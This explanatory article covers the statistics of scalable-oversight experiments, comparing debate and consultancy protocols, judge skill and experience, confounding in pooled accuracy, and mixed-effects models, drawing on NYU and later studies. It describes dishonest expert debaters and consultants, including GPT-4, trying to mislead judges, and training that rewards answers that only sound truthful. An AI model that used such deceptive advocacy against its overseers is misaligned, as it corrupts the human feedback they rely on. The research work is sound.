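# Judge skill and experience in the analysis of AI oversight experiments

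## Judges, protocols and accuracy in human oversight experiments

AI oversight experiments measure how well people can check answers that they could not have worked out themselves. A judge tries to pick the right answer to a question from two options, with the help of a procedure called a protocol. In one common protocol, two experts argue for opposite answers, and in another, the judge questions a single expert who may be dishonest. The researchers know the correct answers, so they can count how often judges are right, and they usually report one percentage for each protocol. That percentage depends on how good the protocol is and on who the judges are, because judges differ in ability and experience, and some judge far more questions than others.

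### Why the judge knows less than the experts

Developers train AI models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or rank a model's outputs and training makes outputs like the preferred ones more likely. This works only as far as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if raters cannot do this, the model learns to sound truthful without necessarily being truthful. The risk grows as models take on questions that their supervisors could not answer. Researchers call the problem of supervising such models scalable oversight.

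One proposed solution is debate, in which two equally capable AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. Irving and colleagues suggested it in 2018, hoping that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. This is difficult to test with real judges because in the cases that matter most, nobody knows the right answer, so an experimenter cannot mark a judge's decision right or wrong.

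The usual way around this is a design called sandwiching. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, one of the researchers on the New York University (NYU) experiments explains that the experimenter checks whether a protocol lifts non-experts to the level of experts, instead of trying to lift people to a superhuman level.

An easy way to create an expert is to let one person read a long text and keep it from another. Michael and colleagues did this at NYU with science fiction stories averaging about 27,700 characters. The debaters read the story, while the judge saw only their arguments and the short quotations they chose to reveal. The questions came from the hard portion of QuALITY, a reading comprehension dataset. Most test readers who had only 45 seconds with the story got these questions wrong, and all those with unlimited time got them right. Because the stories are fiction, general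 knowledge barely helped the judges, and in 91% of debates they initially gave each answer a 45% to 55% chance of being correct.

In a hidden-story experiment, the judge's handicap is a missing document. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, call this handicap artificial, since people supervising very capable AI may also fall short in mathematics, logic or factual knowledge. They tried a wider range of tasks, with weaker language models standing in for human judges. Debate beat unaided answering on tasks with a hidden article but gave little or no advantage on the others. This fits the review of earlier work in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which notes that debate can do well on hidden passages because it brings the passage's evidence to the judge. A high score in a hidden-text experiment is therefore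 good evidence that a protocol brings out hidden facts, but weaker evidence that it would help a judge follow reasoning beyond the judge's own.

Some researchers do not use the hidden text. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people with strong views on COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used scientific and technological developments little known to the public and had the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 argue the cases. These judges could already hold an opinion when they started, so both teams asked for an answer before and after the protocol.

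### A debate and a consultancy on the same question

In the NYU study, the judge begins each debate by reading the question and stating how likely each answer seems. Two debaters, each defending one answer, then write opening statements without seeing each other's. The judge then comments or asks questions, the debaters reply in turn, and this repeats until the judge decides to stop. Each speech can be up to 750 characters long, including up to 250 characters of quotations from the story. The software highlights the quotations so the judge knows they are word for word.

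Consultancy is debate with one of the two experts removed. The remaining expert, the consultant, argues for one answer, which is correct half the time, and gets double the space so that the judge reads about as much per round as in a debate. Michael and colleagues designed it as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which a person faces a single expert they cannot trust. A judge who believed every consultant or tossed a coin after every debate would be right 50% of the time, so both protocols have the same chance accuracy.

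Michael and colleagues print transcripts of both protocols on one question about "The Cool War", a spy story: why did Pashkov, a Russian agent, sell small arms to some Cubans? The correct answer, A, is that he wanted a scapegoat for his own plans. Answer B is that he wanted the Cubans to make trouble for the Americans. Michael and colleagues say they cherry-picked these transcripts, so the pair illustrates how the protocols work but doesn't show how often either succeeds.

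In the debate, the judge started at 50% for each answer. Debater A quoted a passage about the arrest of two Cuban agents, who claimed someone had framed them. Debater B quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The judge moved to 70% for B and asked A to explain what an ambulance in the evidence had to do with the plan. After the next round, the judge leaned slightly towards A and asked exactly how the framing had worked. A then quoted the decisive line, in which Pashkov leaves in a stolen car an invoice he had taken from the Cubans. B had more quotations from the sale but no reply to this one. The judge noticed this, put 99% on A and ended the debate after three rounds.

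The consultant in the other session had to defend B and relied on the same remark about disturbances close to the United States. This judge was suspicious from early on, asked for evidence for A, and demanded the opening and closing passages of the story. The consultant mentioned the Cubans' arrest but dismissed it as a hard case to make. The consultant even quoted the line in which Pashkov pockets the invoice, but never the one in which he plants it. After eleven speeches, the judge wrongly chose B with 60% confidence, remarking that the consultant could be hiding evidence.

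A judge's score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability they placed on the right answer, minus 0.05 for every time they prolonged the session. Before that deduction, the debate judge scored about −0.01 and the consultancy judge about −1.32. Stopping immediately at 50% would have scored −1, so the consultancy judge would have done better by asking nothing. Accuracy is a cruder measure because it records only which answer the judge favoured, so a hesitant mistake counts the same as a confident one.

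The second debater probably explains a large part of the difference, having had every reason to bring up what a consultant would leave out. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the consultancy errors, judges had failed to extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that judges side more often with stronger consultants and so make more mistakes. But the NYU rules also allowed each participant to judge only one question per story, so the two "Cool War" decisions presumably came from different people, and the first may simply have been the better judge.

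### Session, skill and experience

A session is one judge deciding one question under one protocol. The two transcripts above are two sessions, even though they share a question.

Skill is a judge's tendency to be right on questions of a given difficulty. The definition includes difficulty because a judge who gets 90% of easy questions right may be less skilled than one who gets 75% of hard ones right. Researchers cannot observe skill directly, so they estimate it from a judge's decisions, and the estimate is unreliable when there are few decisions.

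Experience is what a judge has done before a given session, usually measured by the number of earlier sessions. Unlike skill, researchers can count it directly from the records without knowing whether the judge's earlier decisions were right.

A judge can have either skill or experience without the other. In an invented example, Tom has judged 40 sessions but still gets only about half of his questions right, because he decides after the opening statements and never gives the other side time to answer. Ines starts with no judging experience, but she is usually right from the first day because her work has taught her to ask what an advocate is leaving out.

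In 25% of the mistaken debate decisions that Michael and colleagues examined, the judge had stopped after a single round. Practice might correct this habit if judges find out when they were wrong. The NYU judges learned the correct answer after every session, and the team later met regularly to review the sessions that had gone badly. Without such feedback, a judge can keep repeating the same mistake. More experience may well bring more skill, but researchers have to show this from the data rather than assume it from the number of sessions judged.

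A single count may also not show what kind of practice a judge has had. When the regular review meetings began at NYU, the participants were already used to judging debates between humans, but consultancy and AI debaters were fairly new to them. The 19 participants also took turns as debaters, and inventing a plausible case for a wrong answer presumably helps a judge spot one.

Studies differ widely in how much judging each person does. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, 507 people judged one session each. The 369 participants whose decisions count in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) each completed one practice round, with immediate feedback, before the main debate. Rahman and colleagues had 68 judges, who completed an average of 8.8 debates and 6.6 consultancies each. The NYU group was smaller still and produced 413 sessions between February and August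 2023. All four studies report the accuracy of "human judges", but these range from first-timers in one study to people with months of practice in another.

### The rows behind the percentage

The raw results of such an experiment form a table with one row for each session. The rows below are invented and use Tom and Ines again.

| Judge | Question | Protocol | Date | Judge's earlier sessions | Right? |
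|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | 1 | Debate | 3 March | 40 | No |
| Tom | 2 | Debate | 4 March | 41 | Yes |
| Ines | 1 | Debate | 4 March | 0 | Yes |
| Tom | 3 | Consultancy | 6 March | 42 | No |
| Ines | 2 | Debate | 9 March | 1 | Yes |
| Ines | 3 | Consultancy | 10 March | 2 | Yes |
| Tom | 4 | Consultancy | 11 March | 43 | No |
| Ines | 4 | Consultancy | 12 March | 3 | Yes |

The usual headline figure is the percentage of rows with a correct answer under each protocol. For debate it is three out of four, or 75%, and for consultancy it is two out of four, or 50%. This calculation uses only the protocol column and the last column, leaving out the other four.

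The judge column shows that Ines was right every time and Tom once in four attempts, on the same questions. The question column shows a flaw in the design: both debates were about questions 1 and 2, and both consultancies were about questions 3 and 4. If questions 3 and 4 were harder, that may explain the whole gap between debate and consultancy. The date and the number of earlier sessions let a researcher check whether judges improve with experience. A researcher who has kept the dates of every session, including practice rounds, can work out the number of earlier sessions from the date and judge columns.

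Real tables can have more columns. A useful column for consultancy shows whether the consultant was defending the right answer, because dishonest human consultants in the NYU study deceived their judges 40% of the time, and judges did much better with honest ones. A table for the study by Rahman and colleagues also needs a column for the judge's answer before the session.

In the NYU study's headline result, judges were right in 84% of 154 debates between humans and 74% of 96 consultancies with a human consultant. Michael, Rein and Bowman (2023) also fitted a statistical model that accounts for who judged each session, and they made the dataset public through the university's archive.

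### Log-odds

Models of judge skill rarely use percentages directly, because the improvement that a percentage point represents depends on the judge's starting accuracy. Going from 50% to 55% eliminates one mistake in ten, while going from 94% to 99% eliminates five in six. Accuracy also cannot exceed 100%, so no protocol can add ten points for a judge who is already right 95% of the time.

Log-odds avoid this. Write *p* for the chance of being right. Dividing it by the chance of being wrong gives the odds, and the natural logarithm of the odds is the log-odds:

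log-odds = ln( *p* / (1 − *p*) )

| Chance of being right | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 75% | 3 to 1 | 1.1 |
| 86% | about 6 to 1 | 1.8 |

On the log-odds scale, guessing (50% accuracy) is zero and anything worse is negative (25% is −1.1). Adding a fixed amount on this scale multiplies the odds by a fixed amount. For example, adding 1.1 triples the odds, which takes a judge from 50% to 75%, and adding another 1.1 takes the judge from 75% to 90%. A protocol with a constant benefit in log-odds can therefore raise a weak judge's accuracy by 25 percentage points and a better judge's by 15. The NYU accuracies of 84% and 74% are roughly 1.7 and 1.0 on this scale, a gap of about 0.6 before rounding.

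A perfect record gives infinite log-odds. Ines was right in all four sessions, so her odds are 4 to 0, but four sessions are far too few to show that she never makes a mistake.

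## How a few practised judges can raise a protocol's pooled accuracy

The pooled accuracy usually reported for a protocol counts every session equally, so a judge with 30 sessions has six times the influence of a judge with five. If the busiest judges are also the most skilled, the figure mostly reflects their accuracy. If they also judged more debates than consultancies, debate can appear to improve accuracy even when it has no effect.

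### Pooled and judge-averaged accuracy

Researchers can average the same decisions in two ways. Suppose that *J* judges take part, and that judge *j* decides *n*ⱼ sessions under a protocol and gets *c*ⱼ of them right. Pooled accuracy adds up the correct sessions of all judges and divides by the total number of sessions (Σ means "sum over all judges"):

pooled accuracy = Σ*c*ⱼ / Σ*n*ⱼ

Judge-averaged accuracy starts with each judge's own accuracy, *a*ⱼ = *c*ⱼ / *n*ⱼ, and takes the mean:

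judge-averaged accuracy = Σ*a*ⱼ / *J*

The two agree if all judges have the same number of sessions or the same accuracy. Otherwise, they differ by a simple amount:

pooled − judge-averaged = covariance of *n*ⱼ and *a*ⱼ / mean of *n*ⱼ

The covariance is positive when busier judges tend to be more accurate, which raises pooled accuracy above the judges' average, and negative when they tend to be less accurate.

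Both figures are valid, but they have different uses. A developer who wants to train a model on the judges' decisions needs the pooled figure, which is the share of those decisions that are right. The judge average is better for estimating how well a typical member of the group judges. However, it gives a judge with five sessions the same weight as one with 30, so a single lucky guess by an occasional judge can noticeably change the result.

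### When veterans judge more of the debates

In an invented study, two veteran judges are each right 92% of the time and eight novices are each right 72% of the time. These rates are the same under debate and consultancy, so debate gives no judge an advantage. The veterans judge 60 of the 100 debates but only 10 of the 100 consultancies, with sessions split evenly within each group. The table shows the expected number of correct decisions, so some entries are fractions.

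| Judges | Debates | Right | Consultancies | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 veterans | 60 | 55.2 | 10 | 9.2 |
| 8 novices | 40 | 28.8 | 90 | 64.8 |
| All ten | 100 | 84 | 100 | 74 |

Pooled accuracy is 84% for debate and 74% for consultancy. These figures were chosen to match the NYU headline results, but they don't establish whether the real gap arose this way. Judge-averaged accuracy is 76% for both protocols, because the two veterans score 92% and the other eight judges score 72%, which averages 76% however many sessions each judge has. The veterans judged extra debates, which raises the pooled figure for debate eight points above this average. They judged few consultancy sessions, which lowers the pooled figure for consultancy two points below it.

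Statisticians call this confounding. The mix of judges changes along with the protocol, so in a simple comparison the effect of the judges' skill looks like an effect of the protocol. If the protocol makes no difference, the false gap is the difference between the veterans' shares of sessions under the two protocols, multiplied by their lead in accuracy over the novices. Here it is 50 percentage points times 0.20, or 10 points. The gap disappears if the veterans judge the same share of sessions under both protocols, or if veterans and novices are equally accurate.

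Practised judges can end up concentrated in one protocol without anyone manipulating the study. A team might start with debates when it has only two judges, and add consultancy after recruiting more. Practised judges might also prefer debates and sign up for more of them.

The judge average corrects for the mix only if the same people judge both protocols. If the two veterans had judged no consultancies, the judge average for consultancy would cover only the novices and fall to 72%, compared with 76% for debate.

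A better remedy is to give each judge about the same number of sessions under each protocol. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) did this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their 21 human judges read arguments by AI models about the same kind of science fiction stories as at NYU, again without seeing the stories themselves. The judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. Each judge contributed about equally to both figures, so an unequal mix of judges can explain little of the gap.

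Khan and colleagues faced a similar imbalance within consultancy. They decided at random whether each consultant would defend the right answer, so some judges met more honest consultants than others. A hypothetical judge who is right 90% of the time with honest consultants and 60% with dishonest ones would be expected to score 75% with equal numbers of each, but 78% if 12 of 20 consultants were honest. To remove this element of luck when comparing judges, they calculated each judge's accuracy separately for honest and dishonest consultants and averaged the two.

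### When only the veterans benefit

Equal shares make the comparison fair, but the size of the gap can still depend on who the judges are. Suppose now that the veterans are right in 82% of consultancies and 92% of debates, while the novices stay at 72% in both. Debate does improve accuracy, but only for the two veterans among the ten judges.

| Veterans' share of sessions under both protocols | Debate | Consultancy | Gap |
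|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 84% | 78% | 6 points |
| 20% | 76% | 74% | 2 points |

Two teams could run this study with the same ten people and protocols, and one could report three times the benefit of the other without either making a mistake. However, a new group of novices would gain less than six points.

Judge-averaged accuracy doesn't solve this problem. It gives a gap of two points because the veterans, who are 20% of the judges, gain ten points and the novices gain nothing. A single average of either kind conceals this difference, so the researcher has to report the gain separately for different levels of skill.

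### When strong judges hide a benefit

The opposite error is to miss a benefit because the judges are already good. Suppose that debate adds 0.7 to every judge's log-odds, which roughly doubles the odds of being right. A judge who starts at 75% rises to about 86%, a gain of 11 points, while one who starts at 89% gains 5 points and reaches about 94%. Researchers who recruit only judges who start near 89% may well conclude that debate hardly matters.

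An unequal mix of judges can hide almost all of debate's benefit in the pooled results. If the stronger judges handle 80% of the consultancies but only 10% of the debates, pooled accuracy is about 86% for consultancy and 87% for debate, even though debate doubles every judge's odds of being correct.

Two judges can gain the same amount in log-odds but different amounts in percentage points, so researchers who claim that a protocol helps weak judges more or less than strong ones should say which scale they are using.

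### AI judges of different strength in 2024

Researchers can test whether a protocol's benefit depends on the judge's skill more easily with AI judges than with people, because they can show the same transcript to several models. Khan and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo judge 400 questions using the same arguments, all of which GPT-4-Turbo had written.

With stronger judges, accuracy rose clearly in debate but barely moved in consultancy. The headline figures for AI judges were 76% with debate, 54% with consultancy and 48% with no help. Khan and colleagues also measured how much of a judge's handicap each protocol removes:

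performance gap recovered = (accuracy with protocol − accuracy with no help) / (accuracy with full story − accuracy with no help)

Debate recovered about 60% of the gap, and its lead over the other protocols grew with the judge's capability. Consultancy recovered less as judges became more capable. This may be partly because weak judges lose track of an argument. GPT-3.5-Turbo became markedly less accurate when debates ran beyond two rounds, while GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy stayed about the same.

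Debate beat consultancy for all three AI judges, and in that sense Khan and colleagues were right to conclude that it is robust to variation in judge skill. But the size of its advantage depended on the judge.

Kenton and colleagues compared debate with letting the judge answer alone, and found that a judge can be too weak to benefit from debate. Gemini Pro 1.5 argued both sides, and four models judged. On tasks with an article hidden from the judge, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma7B, which did no better than alone. On tasks with no hidden text, debate helped GPT-3.5 and made no clear difference for Gemini Pro 1.0, while Gemma7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 did worse with it. As a judge, Gemini Pro 1.5 was the same model as the debaters, so it had little to learn from them.

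### Weak AI judges in 2026

These models are now old, but newer ones show a similar split. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested a looser form of debate in which one model, the proposer, solves a problem and another, the critic, decides whether to agree. The judge then decides whether the solution is correct. In the consultancy used for comparison, the proposer explains its own solution without a critic, so it isn't forced to defend a wrong answer half the time.

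The first experiments covered 976 programming problems and 120 abstract logic puzzles. The same team (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) then added mathematics in *When does debate help a weak judge?* Altogether they tested eight combinations of debater, judge and subject. The last column gives a range of plausible values for the true gain.

| Subject | Debater | Judge | Accuracy gain over consultancy (points) | 95% interval |
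|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 10.9 | 4.2 to 17.6 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 10.8 | 5.0 to 17.5 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 7.6 | 5.2 to 9.7 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.3 | −0.4 to 3.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.6 | −2.2 to 3.4 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 5.0 | 1.8 to 8.1 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 2.5 | 1.0 to 4.1 |
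| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 1.5 | −0.5 to 3.4 |

Elasky and colleagues published these accuracies after a commenter questioned their main measure, macro-F1, which averages a judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions. A judge who nearly always agrees with the proposer therefore gets a lower score. The commenter worried that this might favour debate, since judges agree more readily in consultancy. The gains in plain accuracy are smaller in most rows, but five of the eight are still clearly above zero.

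Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps once a judge is capable enough, and that the threshold varies by subject. The gpt-oss-20B judge fits this pattern, since it gained in mathematics but not clearly in programming. However, its gain in mathematics may reflect harm from consultancy's one-sided advocacy more than help from debate. Its macro-F1 was 0.750 when it saw the proposed solution without further argument, 0.746 with debate and 0.682 with consultancy.

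A judge's ability to solve problems alone poorly predicts whether it will gain from debate. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of the logic puzzles but gained almost 11 points from debate, while gpt-oss-20B could solve 59% of the programming problems and gained almost nothing. In the earlier paper's five pairings, a better predictor was whether the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic and judge were about equally good at this.

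The judges in those two pairings also checked less of the work themselves when a critic was present. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, gpt-oss-20B had verified the solution itself in 67% to 82% without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. It tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. The researchers acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and in the three programming pairings, the order of the judges' own solving ability did match the order of the gains.

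Judge strength can change which protocol works best. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, compared debate with a protocol in which two expert models look for the source of their disagreement and may revise their answers. The judge sees either a shared answer or whatever disagreement remains. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the experts, the weakest judges were 6.3 points more accurate with this protocol than with debate, while the two stronger tiers of judges were 3.7 and 2.8 points more accurate with debate.

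This is probably because the collaborative protocol leaves the judge little to do. The experts nearly always reached agreement, and GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, then accepted their answer at least 99.5% of the time. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o-mini was right 63.9% of the time after a debate, and another judge, Gemma-3-4B, was right 50.0% of the time. After the collaborative protocol, they scored 67.5% and 65.9%. The choice of judge matters much less under such a protocol, but the judge will rarely catch a wrong answer that the experts agree on.

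*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF (2026)* reports a case in which a weaker judge benefited more from a longer debate. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), an AI judge supplies the reward during training. The experiment used a deliberately weakened judge and gave one debater an extra turn to answer its critic. The extra turn raised accuracy more than it did with the standard judge, almost to the level the standard judge reached without it. This doesn't directly contradict the other studies, because the debaters here were learning during the experiment and the comparison was between shorter and longer debates. But it does show that weak judges don't always benefit less.

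### From AI judges to people

In Khan and colleagues' study, the people were better judges than the AI models under every protocol, but they gained less from debate. Their accuracy was 10 points higher with debate than with consultancy (88% against 78%), while the AI judges' was 22 points higher (76% against 54%). Stronger judges therefore don't always gain more from debate. Much of the difference comes from the people having less room to improve, but the AI judges still gained more in log-odds (about 1.0, against 0.7 for the people).

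Khan and colleagues also found that human judges' accuracy varied less in debate than in consultancy, mainly because it varied so much with dishonest consultants. This suggests that debate most helps judges whom dishonest consultants easily mislead. But some of the variation must be luck, because each judge made only about 45 of the final test's 953 decisions, and only about 11 of those involved a dishonest consultant. Over 11 sessions, a judge whose true accuracy is 65% will typically score about 14 points too high or too low by chance. Over 23 debates, a judge whose true accuracy is 88% will typically be off by only about 7 points.

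More recent evidence shows that people and AI judges can respond differently to the same kind of debate. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, people's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from about 85% to 79%, though this could be chance, and that of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. The larger AI models already knew much more about the topics than the people did, so they had less to gain. A team that tested only Claude Sonnet 4 would have wrongly expected debate not to help people.

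Carro and colleagues found that participants who began with low confidence improved by about four points more than confident ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Low confidence is also not the same as low skill, which the study could not estimate because each person took part in only one session.

A stronger AI judge differs from a weaker one in general ability, whereas a veteran and a novice human judge may be equally able and differ only in how many debates they have judged. Khan and colleagues tried two rough equivalents of practice for AI judges, both using debates from the NYU study. Further training on 569 examples, with only the right answers as the target, made GPT-3.5-Turbo about as accurate as Claude 2.1. Putting a few worked examples into the judge's instructions raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy by about six points but did not help GPT-3.5-Turbo. Practice may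 likewise help some people much more than others, but researchers can find out only by following the same people over many sessions.

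## Mixed-effects models of judge skill

A mixed-effects model uses one table of sessions to estimate both how much a protocol helps and how much judges differ. It predicts the log-odds that a judge will be right in a given session by adding several terms. The NYU team used one to check whether debate still beat consultancy once they accounted for who judged each session.

### Building the model term by term

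The simplest model gives every session the same log-odds of a correct decision:

log-odds = β₀

Statisticians call β₀ the intercept. If judges are right in 80% of all sessions, it is about 1.4.

The next term lets accuracy differ between protocols. The researcher picks one protocol as the reference, here debate, and adds a number for the other:

log-odds = β₀ + β₁C

C is 1 in a consultancy and 0 in a debate. β₀ is now the log-odds of a correct judgment in debate, and β₁ is the change in log-odds from debate to consultancy. For the NYU accuracies of 84% in debate and 74% in consultancy, β₀ is about 1.7 and β₁ about −0.6. This model only restates pooled accuracy on another scale, so a difference between the judges in the two protocols can still look like an effect of the protocol.

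To deal with that, the researcher adds a term for the judge:

log-odds = β₀ + β₁C + uⱼ

uⱼ is the amount by which judge *j* is better or worse than average. A researcher could estimate it as a separate number for each judge, unconnected to the others, which would make it a fixed effect like β₁. A random effect instead assumes that the judges' deviations come from a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero, and the researcher estimates the variance of that distribution. Fixed effects suit protocols, because the researcher wants to know about these particular protocols. Random effects suit judges, because the next study will use different people, and the variance indicates how much they are likely to differ. A mixed-effects model contains both kinds.

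The judge term lets the model compare each judge's debates with that judge's consultancies. A veteran who does well under both protocols gets a high uⱼ, so the model no longer attributes all of the veteran's skill to debate.

The model still assumes that every judge loses the same amount in consultancy. A random slope removes that assumption:

log-odds = β₀ + β₁C + uⱼ + wⱼC

wⱼ is judge *j*'s own adjustment to the consultancy effect. In an invented case where β₁ is −0.6, Tom might have a wⱼ of −0.4, so that he loses 1.0 in consultancy, while Ines has +0.6 and loses nothing. The variance of wⱼ measures how unevenly judges benefit from debate. To estimate it, researchers need judges who have tried both protocols.

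Questions and debaters can have random effects too:

log-odds = β₀ + β₁C + uⱼ + wⱼC + question + honest expert − dishonest expert

The question term is high for easy questions and low for hard ones. The two expert terms represent the skill of the experts who defend each answer. A skilled honest debater makes the judge more likely to be right, while a skilled dishonest one makes a mistake more likely. A consultancy has only one expert, so only one of these two terms is present. Researchers can separate the terms in the model only if the sessions overlap enough in their judges, questions and experts. If only one judge decides a question, for example, they cannot tell whether a mistake came from a weak judge or a hard question.

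### Partial pooling

A random effect produces partial pooling, which pulls each judge's estimated accuracy towards the group's average, most strongly for judges with few sessions. If a judge has been right in all of five debates, the estimate falls between 100%, which is hard to believe after five decisions, and the group's average, which ignores the judge's record.

The weight that the judge's own record gets is roughly:

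weight = σ² / (σ² + 1 / (*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*)))

Here σ² is the variance of skill between judges, *n* is the judge's number of sessions and *p* is the chance of being right. The last part of the formula measures the uncertainty in the judge's own log-odds, which shrinks as sessions accumulate. The weight also grows with σ², because when judges differ little, an unusual record is more likely to be luck.

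The judges in the following table are invented, but the estimates use the NYU figures for human debate (a typical accuracy of 86% and a variance of 0.2).

| Judge's record | Own accuracy | Estimate after partial pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 5 right out of 5 | 100% | 87% |
| 30 right out of 30 | 100% | 91% |
| 2 right out of 5 | 40% | 80% |
| 12 right out of 30 | 40% | 62% |

A mixed-effects model gives a judge with a perfect record finite log-odds, and it can give two judges with the same accuracy very different estimates. The 19 NYU participants judged an average of about eight human debates each. With eight debates, a judge's own record gets only about one sixth of the weight, so the estimate depends mostly on the group.

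When judges are unevenly spread across protocols, a judge term with partial pooling reduces confounding by judge skill but may not remove it. If the strongest judges mostly judged debates, the model underestimates their skill by pulling it towards the average, so the estimated effect of debate includes some of their skill. Researchers can guard against this by adding each judge's share of debates as another term. Fixed effects for judges also solve the problem, but judges who were always right or always wrong then contribute nothing to the comparison.

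### Participants and results at New York University

Twelve of the 19 people who debated and judged for Michael and colleagues were undergraduates on the university's debate team with at least a year of competitive experience. Six were members of the research team, and three of them had also debated competitively. The last was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning for six years. The participants earned an hourly wage regardless of their results, and leaderboards ranked them separately as judges, honest debaters and dishonest debaters.

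The 413 sessions cover four settings: debate and consultancy, each with either human experts or GPT-4. With GPT-4, judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies, and neither figure differed clearly from the 84% and 74% with human experts. GPT-4 seems to have been bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when an AI consultant defended the wrong answer but only 74% when it defended the right one.

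Michael and colleagues report a p-value of 0.04 from a proportion test for the ten-point gap between human debate and human consultancy. If the two protocols were equally good and all sessions were independent, a gap at least this large would appear about 4% of the time.

Human debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0 for consultancies. The judges' average score, which accounts for their confidence and the number of rounds, was −0.89 in debate and −1.24 in consultancy. Judges in consultancies therefore scored worse on average than if they had stopped immediately at 50%, which scores −1. These results come from the same sessions as the accuracies, but they make it less likely that debate's advantage is due to chance in a few close decisions.

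The sessions were not independent, as Michael and colleagues acknowledge. To save reading time, they usually had two or three people read a story and debate several questions about it, while the other participants judged. They also ran more than one debate on some questions, and the mix of participants changed between settings. In an appendix, they therefore fitted a mixed-effects model to the data from all four settings.

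### The estimates in percentages

The NYU model has a fixed effect for each setting, a random effect for each judge's overall skill, and a random slope for each judge in every setting except human debate, the reference setting. The intercept is estimated at 1.8 and the variance of overall skill at 0.2.

| Setting | Effect on log-odds | p-value | Slope variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 0 (reference) | – | 0 (fixed) |
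| Human consultancy | −0.7 | 0.0487 | 0.3 |
| AI debate | −0.5 | 0.2646 | 0.6 |
| AI consultancy | 0.0 | 0.9435 | 2.8 |

A typical judge, whose random effects are all zero, has log-odds of 1.8 in human debate, or about 86% accuracy. In human consultancy the log-odds fall to 1.8 − 0.7 = 1.1, or about 75%.

The standard deviation between judges is the square root of the variance. For human debate, it is √0.2, or about 0.45. A judge one standard deviation below average has log-odds of 1.35 (79%), and a judge one standard deviation above average has 2.25 (90%). About two thirds of judges should fall between these values. In the other settings, the total variance between judges is the variance of overall skill plus the slope variance. For AI consultancy, this is 0.2 + 2.8 = 3.0, which gives a standard deviation of 1.73.

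| Setting | Observed accuracy | Typical judge | One standard deviation either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 84% | 86% | 79% to 90% |
| Human consultancy | 74% | 75% | 60% to 86% |
| AI debate | 78% | 79% | 60% to 90% |
| AI consultancy | 80% | 86% | 52% to 97% |

In AI consultancy, the model's estimate of the typical judge's accuracy is 86%, clearly above the observed accuracy. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so when judges differ this much, weak judges can fall much further below the typical judge than strong ones can rise above. Averaged over all judges, the model's prediction is about 77%, and this average is the estimate of how many decisions will be right.

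According to these estimates, some people judged AI consultancies barely better than chance, while others were almost always right. Perhaps only some judges learned to recognise GPT-4's clumsy lies. But the estimate of 2.8 rests on 76 sessions, or four per person if all 19 took part. The top of the range, 97%, is also above the 92.5% that Michael and colleagues consider a realistic ceiling, because debaters doubted some of the official answers. The exact range is therefore less reliable than the conclusion that judges differed a lot with AI consultants.

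The variances also imply how far a judge's skill carries over between settings. Any two settings share only the overall skill term, so the correlation between a judge's log-odds in human debate and human consultancy is 0.2 / √(0.2 × 0.5), or about 0.63. The correlation between human debate and AI consultancy is about 0.26. If these figures are roughly right, a researcher could not reliably pick good judges of AI consultants from how well they judged human debates.

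### A slope variance fixed at zero

As is common in such models, the reference setting, here human debate, has no slope variance. Michael and colleagues also assume that a judge's slopes are independent of the judge's overall skill, so each slope can only add variance. The total variance is 0.2 in human debate and must be at least that high in every other setting.

The model therefore could not have shown that judges vary most in human debate. The finding that they vary least there may still be true, and the large estimate for AI consultancy suggests that the data favor it, but the model did not test it. A model with a separate variance for each setting and correlations between settings would test it, though 19 judges may be too few to estimate so many quantities.

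### Missing question, debater and experience terms

The NYU model has no term for the question. Consultancies began four months after debates, so the two protocols' questions may have differed in difficulty. Any such difference would be included in the model's estimate of the effect of consultancy, and could have made debate look better or worse. Judges also tend to make mistakes on the same hard questions, and treating those mistakes as unrelated makes a result look more certain than it is. Ignoring differences in difficulty usually shrinks effects on the log-odds scale, so the true effect of consultancy could be somewhat further from zero than −0.7.

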